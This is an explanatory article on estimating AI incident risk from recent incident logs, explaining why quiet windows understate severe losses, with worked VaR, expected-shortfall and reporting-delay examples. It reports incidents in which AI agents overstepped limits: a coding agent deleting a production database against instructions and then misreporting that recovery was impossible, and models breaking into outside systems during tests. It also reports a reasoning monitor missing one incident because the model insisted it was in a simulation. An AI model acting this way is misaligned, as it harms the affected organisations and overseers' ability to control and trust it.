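# Estimating AI incident risk from recent incident logs, and why quiet periods understate severe risk

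## What a recent incident log can say about risk

Incident-based risk estimation means using a record of the harm a system has already caused to judge how much it is likely to cause in future. Insurers do this with claims and banks do it with trading losses. A growing number of people now do it with artificial intelligence, including underwriters setting premiums, regulators deciding where to look first, and companies deciding whether to give their AI agents wider permissions. (AI agents take actions, such as editing files or sending payments, instead of only answering questions.) The usual method is to treat a recent stretch of the record, often a year, as a fair picture of the period to come. But severe incidents are rare and tend to arrive in bursts, so most recent stretches contain few or none, and estimates based on those stretches understate the risk of severe harm.

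### Terms

An *incident log* is a dated record of harmful or unintended events involving AI systems, with the severity of each event where known. Some logs are public, such as the crowdsourced AI Incident Database, and others are private, such as a company's notes on what its agents did wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of October 2025. The database's editors accept alleged harms and near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD's monitor has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

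*Exposure* is the amount of activity that could have produced an incident, such as agent runs, users or miles driven. *Frequency* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues measure exposure by the autonomous miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. Deepfake software has no such register, so they use the popularity of the main open-source tools as a proxy. The same ten incidents give a different rate for each measure of exposure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore asks for every rate to be stated with its exposure unit. It also separates the decisions an AI system influenced from everything else the business has at stake.

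*Severity* is the size of the harm or loss from one incident, and *tail risk* is the risk from rare events far more severe than the usual ones. A *trailing window* is a fixed-length stretch at the end of the log, such as the last 52 weeks. A *quiet window* is a window with no severe incident.

An imaginary software firm has a coding agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a week. Over the last 52 weeks, the firm logged 40 incidents, mostly wrong edits and broken builds, each costing a few hundred dollars of staff time. The exposure is 52,000 tasks, and the frequency is just under 0.8 incidents per 1,000 tasks. Tail risk comes from rare events that are far more severe. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes one from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes,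 then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. The imaginary firm logged nothing like this, but its log cannot show whether its agent is incapable of such a failure or just has not had one yet.

Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and policy specialists, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Over a similar period, the worst incidents became more severe, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Trout and colleagues warn that three annual data points are weak evidence of a trend, and that the falling ratio does not show how losses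 are divided between small and large ones.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Finance has two standard measures of tail risk. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that one will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, gives the example of a portfolio that should lose no more than ten million dollars over the next day except in 1% of circumstances: its one-day VaR is ten million dollars. If $L$ is the loss over the period and $\alpha$ the stated probability, then

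$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{\ell:\Pr(L\le \ell)\ge \alpha\}.$$

*Expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. Formally it averages the VaR over every level from $\alpha$ upwards:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

Suppose a log records these ten weekly losses, in thousands of dollars, from smallest to largest: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 30. The mean is 5. The 80% VaR is the eighth number, 4, because eight of the ten losses are 4 or less. The 80% ES is the average of the two largest losses, 9 and 30, which is 19.5.

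If the largest weekly loss had been 3,000 instead of 30, the VaR would still be 4, because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its own level, but the ES would rise from 19.5 to 1,504.5. If the week with the loss of 30 dropped out of the window and an ordinary week with a loss of 2 replaced it, the VaR would fall from 4 to 3 and the ES from 19.5 to 6.5. Expected shortfall is used because it reflects the size of the worst losses, but this also makes it depend heavily on whether one of them happens to fall inside the window.

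### Historical simulation

The calculation above used *historical simulation*, which treats the past periods in a window, here ten weeks, as the full range of what the next period could bring. The analyst lists the losses in a window of $N$ periods, gives each a probability of one in $N$, sorts them and reads off the VaR or ES. Before doing this, a bank works out what today's portfolio would have lost on each past day. The equivalent for an AI log would be to rescale each past week's losses to the number of tasks the agent performs now.

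The method is popular because it is simple and needs no formula for the distribution of losses. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) cites a sample of US banks in which 60% used it. Cyentia, a cyber risk research firm, similarly counts incidents over past one-year windows to estimate how likely a company is to have one in the next twelve months.

Equal weights, though, amount to assuming that losses are independent and identically distributed, as Pritsker points out. This means that a bad week does not make the following week any more likely to be bad, and that next week's loss comes from the same distribution as every week in the window. Löfdahl Grelsson (2026), in *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk*, calls the method "parameter free" but "not at all model free". For AI, the assumption of a constant distribution looks doubtful.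 Trout and colleagues put the doubling time of the tasks that agents can complete alone at roughly four months, so a 52-week window spans about three doublings, and its oldest weeks come from a much less capable system than the one now running.

Historical simulation also cannot return a loss larger than the largest in the window, and even that loss may barely affect the estimate. Pritsker's example is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. With a window of 250 trading days, the 1% VaR is the third-worst return. The crash became the worst return, which moved the previous second-worst down to third. That return was almost the same size as the previous third-worst, so the estimated risk barely changed the day after the crash.

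### Three meanings of "understates"

The claim that a trailing window understates severe risk can mean that the estimate is too low in most windows, too low on average over all windows, or too low when the window was quiet. People often confuse these meanings, but an estimator can understate risk in one sense and not in another.

Suppose a severe incident costs one million dollars and has a 1% chance of happening in any given week, independently of other weeks. We ignore smaller losses. An analyst applies historical simulation to the last 52 weeks. The chance that those weeks contain no severe incident is $0.99^{52}$, or about 59%. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars per week.

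| Measure | True value | Estimate after a quiet window | Share of windows with too low an estimate | Average estimate over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 0 | 59% | 10 |
| 97.5% ES | 400 | 0 | 59% | 335 |
| 97.5% VaR | 0 | 0 | 0% | 96 |

The estimate of expected loss is exactly right on average, but it is too low in most windows and always too low after a quiet one. It is zero in 59% of windows and too high in the rest, because even a single severe incident produces an estimate of 19, nearly twice the true value.

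Expected shortfall fails on all three counts. The worst 2.5% of 52 weeks is 1.3 weeks, so a second severe incident fills that tail and a third does not change the estimate. Windows with unusually many severe incidents therefore cannot overestimate risk by enough to offset the underestimates from all the quiet windows.

The estimated VaR is never too low because the true VaR is zero. VaR is the loss at the point where the worst 2.5% of outcomes begin, and the severe incident has a probability of only 1%. The estimate passes every test, but it does not reflect the possible million-dollar loss.

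Which meaning matters depends on who is using the estimate. An insurer with hundreds of unrelated clients, each with its own log, can rely on estimates that are right on average, since the errors roughly cancel. A firm with one log has only one window and knows whether it was quiet, so accuracy averaged over windows it never saw is of little use to it.

Financial data show the same split. Danielsson and Zhou prove that historical simulation gives unbiased estimates of value-at-risk in very large samples, provided losses are independent and their tails are not too heavy. With 300 days of US share prices, they found a 99% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) examines how far distress at one institution spreads to the rest. In its simulations, however, every estimate was too low on average in finite samples, and for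 the risk measures the error shrank slowly as the samples grew. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, tested several methods on simulated portfolios and found that they were accurate at the 95% level but tended to understate risk at 99%.

*Estimation Error in the Assessment of Financial Risk Exposure* observes that what looks like a freak event may be a fairly ordinary one that came after a calm spell, when recent data had pushed the risk estimate too low. This problem gets worse further into the tail. Pritsker makes a corresponding distinction between a value-at-risk (VaR) estimate that is right over the long run and one that is right every day, and regards the second as the stricter requirement.

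A reserve can be the correct size on average and still run out more often than its stated rate. Far out in the tail, underestimating by a given amount usually adds more breaches than overestimating by the same amount prevents. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) calls an estimator unbiased if setting aside the estimated amount leaves no risk by the same measure. This agrees with the ordinary statistical definition for expected loss, but generally not for VaR.

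### Who makes these estimates for AI

Insurers have the most direct need for risk estimates. Trout and colleagues sketch a premium that multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system, the sector and the chance that many clients suffer losses from one cause. They want to measure exposure by AI usage, such as the volume of calls to a model, instead of revenue. They do not think past losses alone are enough for the estimate, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because public databases rarely if ever give an incident's cost in dollars.

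OpenAI publishes figures on content moderation and Anthropic on banned accounts, and Trout and colleagues used both series in their index. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projected incident numbers from the OECD monitor's data for January 2018 to October 2024. Incidents exceed 2,500 a month by 2030 in its worst case and decline after 2025 in its best case. All these figures are counts, which give a data breach and a death the same weight. Researchers who model particular scenarios, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), use historical rates and incident reports to set a baseline without AI, then estimate what AI adds. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats incident history as one of the ideal sources for such probabilities but notes that this history is lacking.

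Some authors have already applied VaR and ES to AI. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, starts from minimum, most likely and maximum values (such as one, five and ten attacks a year) and runs 1,000 simulations of a case in which attackers poison the data behind a ranking algorithm. The average annual loss is 55,884 dollars and the 90th percentile is 87,879. Enríquez then discards results below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, and reports a 95% "AI-VaR" of 81,589 dollars. A standard 95% VaR cannot be below the 90th percentile, but this figure is, because the trimming removed the large losses that VaR is meant to measure.

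*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) simulates a delivery business in which AI takes over forecasting, warehouse picking and transport. Because data on AI failures are scarce, it borrows distributions from similar processes and adds a small chance of extreme failure. In one version, full use of AI lowers the 95% VaR from 42.84 to 30.58 but raises the ES from 50.45 to 63.09. The VaR alone would suggest that AI had made the business safer. In a second version, where each stage can move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, both measures rise. These numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about real warehouses.

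Nagaraj and Lee (2026), at the Federal Reserve, apply expected shortfall to large groups of agents built on one underlying model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A fault in that model hits all of the agents at once, so adding more agents cannot bring expected shortfall below a certain floor. This also limits how far the insurer with hundreds of clients can rely on its errors cancelling, because they cancel only if the clients do not fail together. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and leave calibration to real data as the central open problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, uses a public database of cyber incidents to check that its categories of loss are the relevant ones, but deliberately does not infer claim rates for AI agents from it.

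No study appears to have measured directly, on an AI incident log, how far estimates from trailing windows fall short of the severe losses that follow. Two studies come close, but neither computes a VaR or ES from successive windows and compares it with later losses. Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to infer which phase of growth or decline self-driving incidents were in, and found that agreement with California's mandatory reports was close to chance. This tests what the log records, not how it represents rare events. Yan and colleagues found that earlier incidents help to predict later ones in records of AI agents at work, which is evidence of clustering. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident analysis is still nascent in AI safety, while forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields. Most of the quantitative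 evidence on the size of the error therefore comes from finance, insurance and reliability engineering. Small samples limit estimates from an AI log as they do estimates from share prices, but the size of the error may differ.

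## Building the log and finding what it misses

The imaginary software firm logged 40 incidents in 52 weeks, but that number depends on choices its staff made. They decided which events to write down, whether a fault that recurs in five runs is one incident or five, how to grade the harm, what activity to count alongside the incidents and which date to enter. Another firm with the same agent and the same failures could log 15 incidents or 400. Both firms would also miss failures that nobody noticed, so a window may look quiet only because nobody has yet found a severe incident that happened in it.

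### What counts as an incident

Logs differ most over whether an event has to cause harm to be included. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The Replit deletion a month later caused data loss. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels the first event a demonstrated capability and the second realized harm. The registry holds 487 records of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and 2026, and 184 of them (38%) involved realized harm.

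That share mostly reflects how the events were discovered. Realized harm appears in 179 of the 202 records of attacks or malfunctions in actual use, but in only five of the 285 that came from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability reports. Treating all 487 records as losses would greatly overcount them, while keeping only the 184 with realized harm would discard evidence about failures that could have been severe.

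The OECD monitor, which draws on news articles, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) screened the monitor's entries up to early September for cases where an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and found 6,129 after merging duplicates. The harm requirement does not explain the whole gap, because the paper also merged duplicates and its data ended two months earlier.

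Developers' internal logs can be larger still. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and combines failed attempts with successful ones, and stress tests with real use. Most of the cases had caused no known harm outside the companies, so a company that logged only harm to outsiders would have a nearly empty record for the same months. Labeling near misses separately lets an analyst decide later how serious a case must be to count as an incident.

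### Runs, events, victims and reports

One failure can enter a log many times. The self-driving case study in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* covers 75 incidents that drew 565 media reports. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate entries from 17 kinds of source, then merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They give a campaign with many victims a single record. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise count an ongoing episode and any lawsuits that follow as one incident.

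Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how much an incident count can depend on the unit. During security tests, the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. They attacked one of these organisations in four runs of the same test, so the three incidents took place in six runs. In one of the other incidents, the model affected 15 outside systems on its way to a single company. The count is three by event, six by run and at least 15 by affected system.

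An insurer that pays per event needs the number of events, and an engineer estimating how often a run goes wrong needs the number of runs that went wrong. The exposure has to match whichever unit the log uses. The six runs are also not six independent pieces of evidence, which matters once an estimate allows for clustering.

### Severity and exposure

Kumar and colleagues left financial loss, the obvious measure of severity, out of their analysis because too few records in their registry listed a loss band. Most logs use categories instead, and people grading the same events can rank them differently. In July 2026, Anthropic said the four-run incident had the most serious impact, because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about a different incident because of how the model had behaved.

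Both rankings are reasonable. One is based on the harm that occurred and the other on how much worse similar behaviour could turn out. An insurer calculating past losses needs the first, while a company deciding what permissions to give an agent will care more about the second. People keeping a log with a single severity column have to choose between the two.

The same case shows how much the exposure count matters. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, or about one per 47,000 runs. The company later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security, and the total rose to four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but most of the added transcripts probably came from activity that could not have produced this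 kind of incident, so they do not count as exposure.

Public databases have no comparable count. Kumar and colleagues do not know how many agents were running or how often, and they say their registry cannot support estimates of failure rates.

### Which date to enter

An incident can be dated by when it happened, when somebody discovered it or when the public learned of it. A risk estimate needs the date it happened, because exposure accrues while the system runs, but that date is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues could date 1,036 of 1,901 incidents by when the harm began, and for the other 865 they used the date a database listed for them. Their findings about company filings held with either date, but an estimate from a 52-week window is more sensitive, since a shift of a few months can move an incident in or out.

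Logging incidents by disclosure date also creates bursts. Anthropic's first three incidents happened between April and July, but all three would be logged under 30 July, which an analyst could easily mistake for clustering.

The table sets the four kinds of log side by side.

| Log | Where entries come from | Size in 2026 | What one entry covers | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, mainly news | 1,597 incidents (July) | An event and all reports about it, including near misses | No |
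| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles | About 18,935 (November) | An incident or a hazard | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | 487 records (September) | An event, campaign or vulnerability, with realized harm marked | No |
| Developers' internal logs | Transcripts of runs | Tens of thousands of cases under investigation (September) | Varies by company | Possible, since the company can count its runs |

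Only internal logs can supply a true rate, but outsiders seldom see them. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, companies themselves report fewer than 2% of the incidents in the public databases.

### One set of months, three different counts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later. Until then it had no record of Claude breaking into a real organisation's systems. Staff found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April, and the company published them on 30 July. By then it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

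In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic came across a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that the model in this case read personal information about one individual. The record for the first seven months of 2026 changed like this:

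| State of the record | January to March | April to July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 July 2026 | 0 | 3 incidents (6 runs) | 3 incidents (6 runs) |
| After the August discovery | 1 incident (1 run) | 3 incidents (6 runs) | 4 incidents (7 runs) |

An analyst who ran a historical simulation on 22 July, using data from the year to date, would have estimated the risk of such a break-in as zero. Eight days later, the same calculation for the same months would have given a positive number, although the models had not changed.

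The count of four incidents is better supported than the earlier count of three. An automatic filter searched the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. But the company was still searching its own records for one kind of failure, and its own model did much of the reading, so METR's investigation will be a more independent check.

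Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The later assessment found that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. A log therefore needs dated versions, because an analyst who overwrites old entries can't later work out what anyone could have estimated on a given day.

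### Late disclosure and lost records at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its incidents even later. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the earliest of the six dated from the previous October, about eleven months before. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Anyone who judged OpenAI's agents from the public record at the end of June would have missed most of these incidents.

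In September OpenAI also set deadlines for disclosure. It will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer. This should shorten delays overall, but no deadline starts until somebody flags a case. Cases involving third parties are also the most likely to have harmed outsiders. If they are published last, the most recent weeks of the public record will contain a disproportionate share of minor incidents, and a trailing window that ends today will look safer than it was.

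A gap in a log can also mean that the recording software has failed. In November 2025 OpenAI split one large service into smaller ones and set one of them up incorrectly, so its platform began dropping some audit events, which record actions such as creating an access key or adding a user. Investigators use these events to reconstruct AI incidents, though the events are not incidents themselves. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. It discovered the problem on 19 February 2026, after customers reported it, and fixed it in under two and a half hours. It could restore only part of the missing record, and details of who had made each change were permanently lost.

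OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event, and an AI incident log can have a similar alarm. The imaginary firm logs about 0.77 incidents a week, nearly all minor. If they arrive independently, the chance of none in a given six weeks is $e^{-0.77\times 6}$, or about 1%. Six empty weeks would be a good reason to check whether the logging still works. The alarm has to use minor incidents, because long gaps between severe ones are normal.

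### What reporting thresholds leave out

Company filings are an attractive source for a log because they carry legal liability and often give losses in dollars. US-listed companies must disclose matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, a threshold known as materiality. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how many AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and linked 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then read what each company filed in the twelve months after each incident.

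Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company mentioned a related legal consequence without identifying the incident. The filings contained general language about AI risk for 278 of the others, but that language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. The disclosures mostly concerned financial effects and formal legal or regulatory action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million from its self-driving unit, Cruise.

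A log built from filings would therefore have good loss figures for about 2% of incidents and nothing for the rest. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that more severe incidents were more likely to appear in filings, though seven disclosures are too few to be sure. They do not claim that the companies broke any rule. Their 307 incidents had already attracted public attention, so the study does not show how many failures never became public.

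How often companies warn investors also varies with the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted harms into 24 types and checked whether a company had warned investors about the type before the incident. Companies had done so in 67% of cases involving system failures, but in 2% of those involving damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

Media coverage is another threshold, and self-driving cars offer a rare way to measure its effect. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database has no self-driving incidents in 54% of those months, while the state received at least one collision report every month and as many as 22.

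The researchers then used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion or a steady high rate. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}\approx 0.062.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study lists the comparison period as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74. A discrepancy of that size is unlikely to explain the low kappa. A more serious limitation is that collision reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The near-chance agreement is strong evidence against reading trends in frequency from the database alone, but weaker evidence about fatal crashes, which reporters rarely overlook.

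Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. The researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction and found no statistically significant correlation. Most of the missing collisions were apparently never going to enter the database.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Some missing incidents are just reported late, and established methods can adjust for them. During an epidemic, the count for the latest week is always too low because results are still coming in. Epidemiologists estimate the eventual total from the reports so far, a method called *nowcasting*. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that have not yet produced a claim, so they hold a reserve for claims *incurred but not reported* (IBNR).

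Both methods use older periods to learn how quickly reports arrive, then scale up the recent ones. If the log holds $n_t$ incidents from period $t$, and a share $F(d)$ of all the incidents that will ever reach the log does so within a delay $d$, then the estimated total is

$$\hat N_t=\frac{n_t}{F(d)}.$$

The AI Incident Database publishes what it needs for a worked example. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that joined the database from May to July 2026, with the date each one happened. Atherton lists 109 for February to April, and Atherton lists 108 for November to January. Sorting the incidents by when they happened gives this delay table:

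| When the incident happened | Added in the same quarter | Added one quarter later | Added two quarters later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 62 | 28 | 17 | 107 |
| February to April 2026 | 45 | 28 | not yet known | 73 |
| May to July 2026 | 56 | not yet known | not yet known | 56 |

In the last column, incidents appear to have nearly halved. An actuary would correct these counts with the *chain ladder*, which calculates how much each row grows from one quarter to the next. The first two rows started with 62 and 45 incidents and had 90 and 73 one quarter later, so together they grew by a factor of 163/107, or 1.52. The first row then grew from 90 to 107, a factor of 1.19.

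The February to April row has one more quarter of growth to come, so its estimate is 73 × 1.19, or 87. The May to July row has two more, so its estimate is 56 × 1.52 × 1.19, or 101. The corrected series is 107, 87 and 101, with no clear decline. About 59 incidents from the last two quarters had happened but were not yet in the database.

These totals cover only incidents that arrive within three quarters, and many take longer. The 148 additions from May to July included 11 incidents from August to October 2025 and 32 from before August 2025. The three successive lists added 17, 9 and 11 incidents from that August-to-October quarter, so additions were not clearly tapering off.

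The correction also assumes that reports keep arriving at the same speed. Atherton warns that clusters in the lists partly reflect what the editors chose to research. A search for older incidents in Kosovo's local press accounts for five of the 17 late additions in the first row. Without those five, the later estimates fall from 87 to 83 and from 101 to 97. This change is modest, but a larger search could easily produce a false trend.

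Reporting delays also vary by type of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. If severe incidents take longer to be reported than minor ones, a delay table based mostly on minor incidents will correct the severe count too little. A separate table for severe incidents would avoid this problem but would have almost no data, and multiplying a count of zero by any correction factor still gives zero.

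Insurers avoid the last difficulty with the *Bornhuetter–Ferguson method*. They add to the reported count the share of expected incidents that would normally still be unreported, instead of multiplying the count. In the table above, about 45% of incidents enter the log after the quarter in which they happen. An insurer that expected two severe incidents a quarter would add 0.9 after a quarter with none reported, but it has to get the figure of two from outside the log.

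### Incidents nobody looks for

A delay table contains only incidents that somebody eventually found. If $N$ incidents happen and each has a probability $\pi$ of ever reaching the log, the corrected estimate approaches $\pi N$ instead of $N$, and we can't estimate $\pi$ from the delays. For example, if one log records every incident after three months and another records only a tenth of them after three months, their delay tables have the same shape.

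Before 23 July 2026, Anthropic's delay table for break-ins by Claude would have had a zero in every cell, and no correction could have produced four incidents from it. The company found them because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search, but the search then distorted the table. Incidents from April appeared three months late and one from January about seven months late. Those delays depend on when Anthropic decided to look, so we can't tell from them how long the next such incident would take to surface.

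Comparing two logs can sometimes help estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Few repeats imply a large population. This method fails for incident logs because news outlets follow one another's stories and several databases draw on the same outlets. The resulting overlap makes the logs look more complete than they are. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that the duplicates they merged cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

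Automated monitoring raises $\pi$, but perhaps least for the most serious incidents. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. But those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat it as one too. A detection rate measured on easy cases would be too high for an incident like that.

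Gailmard, Spence and colleagues look to the adverse-event reporting systems long used in healthcare and transport in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, since many AI risks may become apparent only after release. Such systems help when somebody notices the harm and has a reason to report it. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic first reached could have filed a report, because they didn't know anything had happened.

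A firm can estimate $\pi$ directly by having people closely examine a few hundred runs picked at random and count the incidents that its usual process missed. This works for common failures, but a sample of that size will almost never contain a severe one. The firm can also stage failures and see how many reach the log. If 45 out of 50 do, $\pi$ is about 0.9 for failures of that kind. But people can stage only the failures they have thought of. For example, before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

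## Computing the plain estimate and measuring how far it falls short

Even a complete log can give an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a firm finds every severe incident and knows its correct date and cost, but has only a year of records. A year is short compared with the usual gap between severe incidents. We can measure the resulting error with an invented example, because we set the true risk and can compare any estimate with it.

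### The 52-week example

A firm's AI agents cost it $10,000 in an ordinary week, through small mistakes that staff have to fix. In a severe week they cost it $1 million. Every week has a 2% chance of being severe, whatever happened in earlier weeks, so the firm has about one severe week a year on average. The firm's analyst does not know the 2% figure and has 52 weeks of logs.

The expected weekly loss is 98% of $10,000 plus 2% of $1 million, or $29,800. The 99% VaR is $1 million, because losses stay at $10,000 in only 98% of weeks and the definition asks for a loss that covers 99%. For the 97.5% ES, severe weeks make up 2 percentage points of the 2.5% tail and ordinary weeks the other 0.5, so in thousands of dollars

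$$\mathrm{ES}_{0.975}=\frac{0.02\times 1000+0.005\times 10}{0.025}=802.$$

The analyst applies historical simulation to the 52 losses. Since 99% of 52 is 51.48, the 99% VaR is the 52nd loss in order, which is the largest. The worst 2.5% of 52 weeks is 1.3 weeks, so the ES counts the largest loss in full and three-tenths of the second largest. With one severe week in the window, the ES estimate is

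$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_{0.975}=\frac{1\times 1000+0.3\times 10}{1.3}\approx 772.$$

With no severe week, all 52 losses are the same and both estimates are $10,000. The chance of such a window is

$$0.98^{52}\approx 0.35.$$

The table gives every case, with money in thousands of dollars.

| Severe weeks in the window | Share of windows | Estimated chance of a severe week | Estimated expected loss | Estimated 99% VaR | Estimated 97.5% ES |
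|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 37.1% | 1.9% | 29 | 1,000 | 772 |
| 2 | 19.3% | 3.8% | 48 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 or more | 8.6% | 5.8% or more | 67 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average over all windows | | 2.0% | 30 | 654 | 569 |
| True value | | 2.0% | 30 | 1,000 | 802 |

As in the earlier example with a 1% chance, the estimated frequency and expected loss are right on average but too low after a quiet window. The ES estimate averages $569,000, which is 29% too low. After a quiet window, it is about one-eightieth of the true value. After a window with one severe week it is 4% too low, and after a window with two or more it is 25% too high.

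An analyst can adjust past losses for growth in two ways. If the firm now runs twice as many agent tasks as it did during the window, the analyst could double every past loss. A severe week would then cost $2 million and still have a 2% chance, for an ES of about $1.6 million. But twice as many tasks more plausibly bring twice as many severe weeks, each still costing $1 million, for an ES of $1 million. After a quiet window, both adjustments give an estimate of $20,000. Analysts in finance face a similar choice when they carry past price changes forward as either percentages or absolute amounts. Löfdahl Grelsson shows that this choice amounts to an assumption about how volatility depends on the price.

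The worst losses also depend on one rare condition in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, where Nagaraj and Lee simulate episodes in which an adversary triggers a failure 3% of the time. The average loss per episode is $1,775, but the 99.9% VaR is $373,084, and triggered episodes make up 98% of the worst 1%. A log of 52 independent episodes of this kind would have a 21% chance of containing no triggered ones, in which case it would hold almost no information about the worst losses.

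### Why lucky and unlucky windows do not cancel

The first severe week in a window raises the ES estimate by about $762,000. The second raises it by another $228,000, and further ones do not change it. If *K* is the number of severe weeks, then in thousands of dollars

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_{0.975}=10+990\times\min\left(\frac{K}{1.3},\,1\right).$$

The cap in this formula causes the whole error. Without it, every severe week would add $762,000, and since the average number of severe weeks is 1.04, the average estimate would be

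$$10+990\times\frac{1.04}{1.3}=802,$$

which is the true value. But a window with two severe weeks would then give an estimate of about $1.53 million, and no week can cost that much. The cap is therefore sensible for any single window, but it removes the large overestimates that would have offset the quiet windows. Mathematically, the estimate is a concave function of *K*, meaning that it flattens as *K* grows, and the average of a concave function is never higher than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality).

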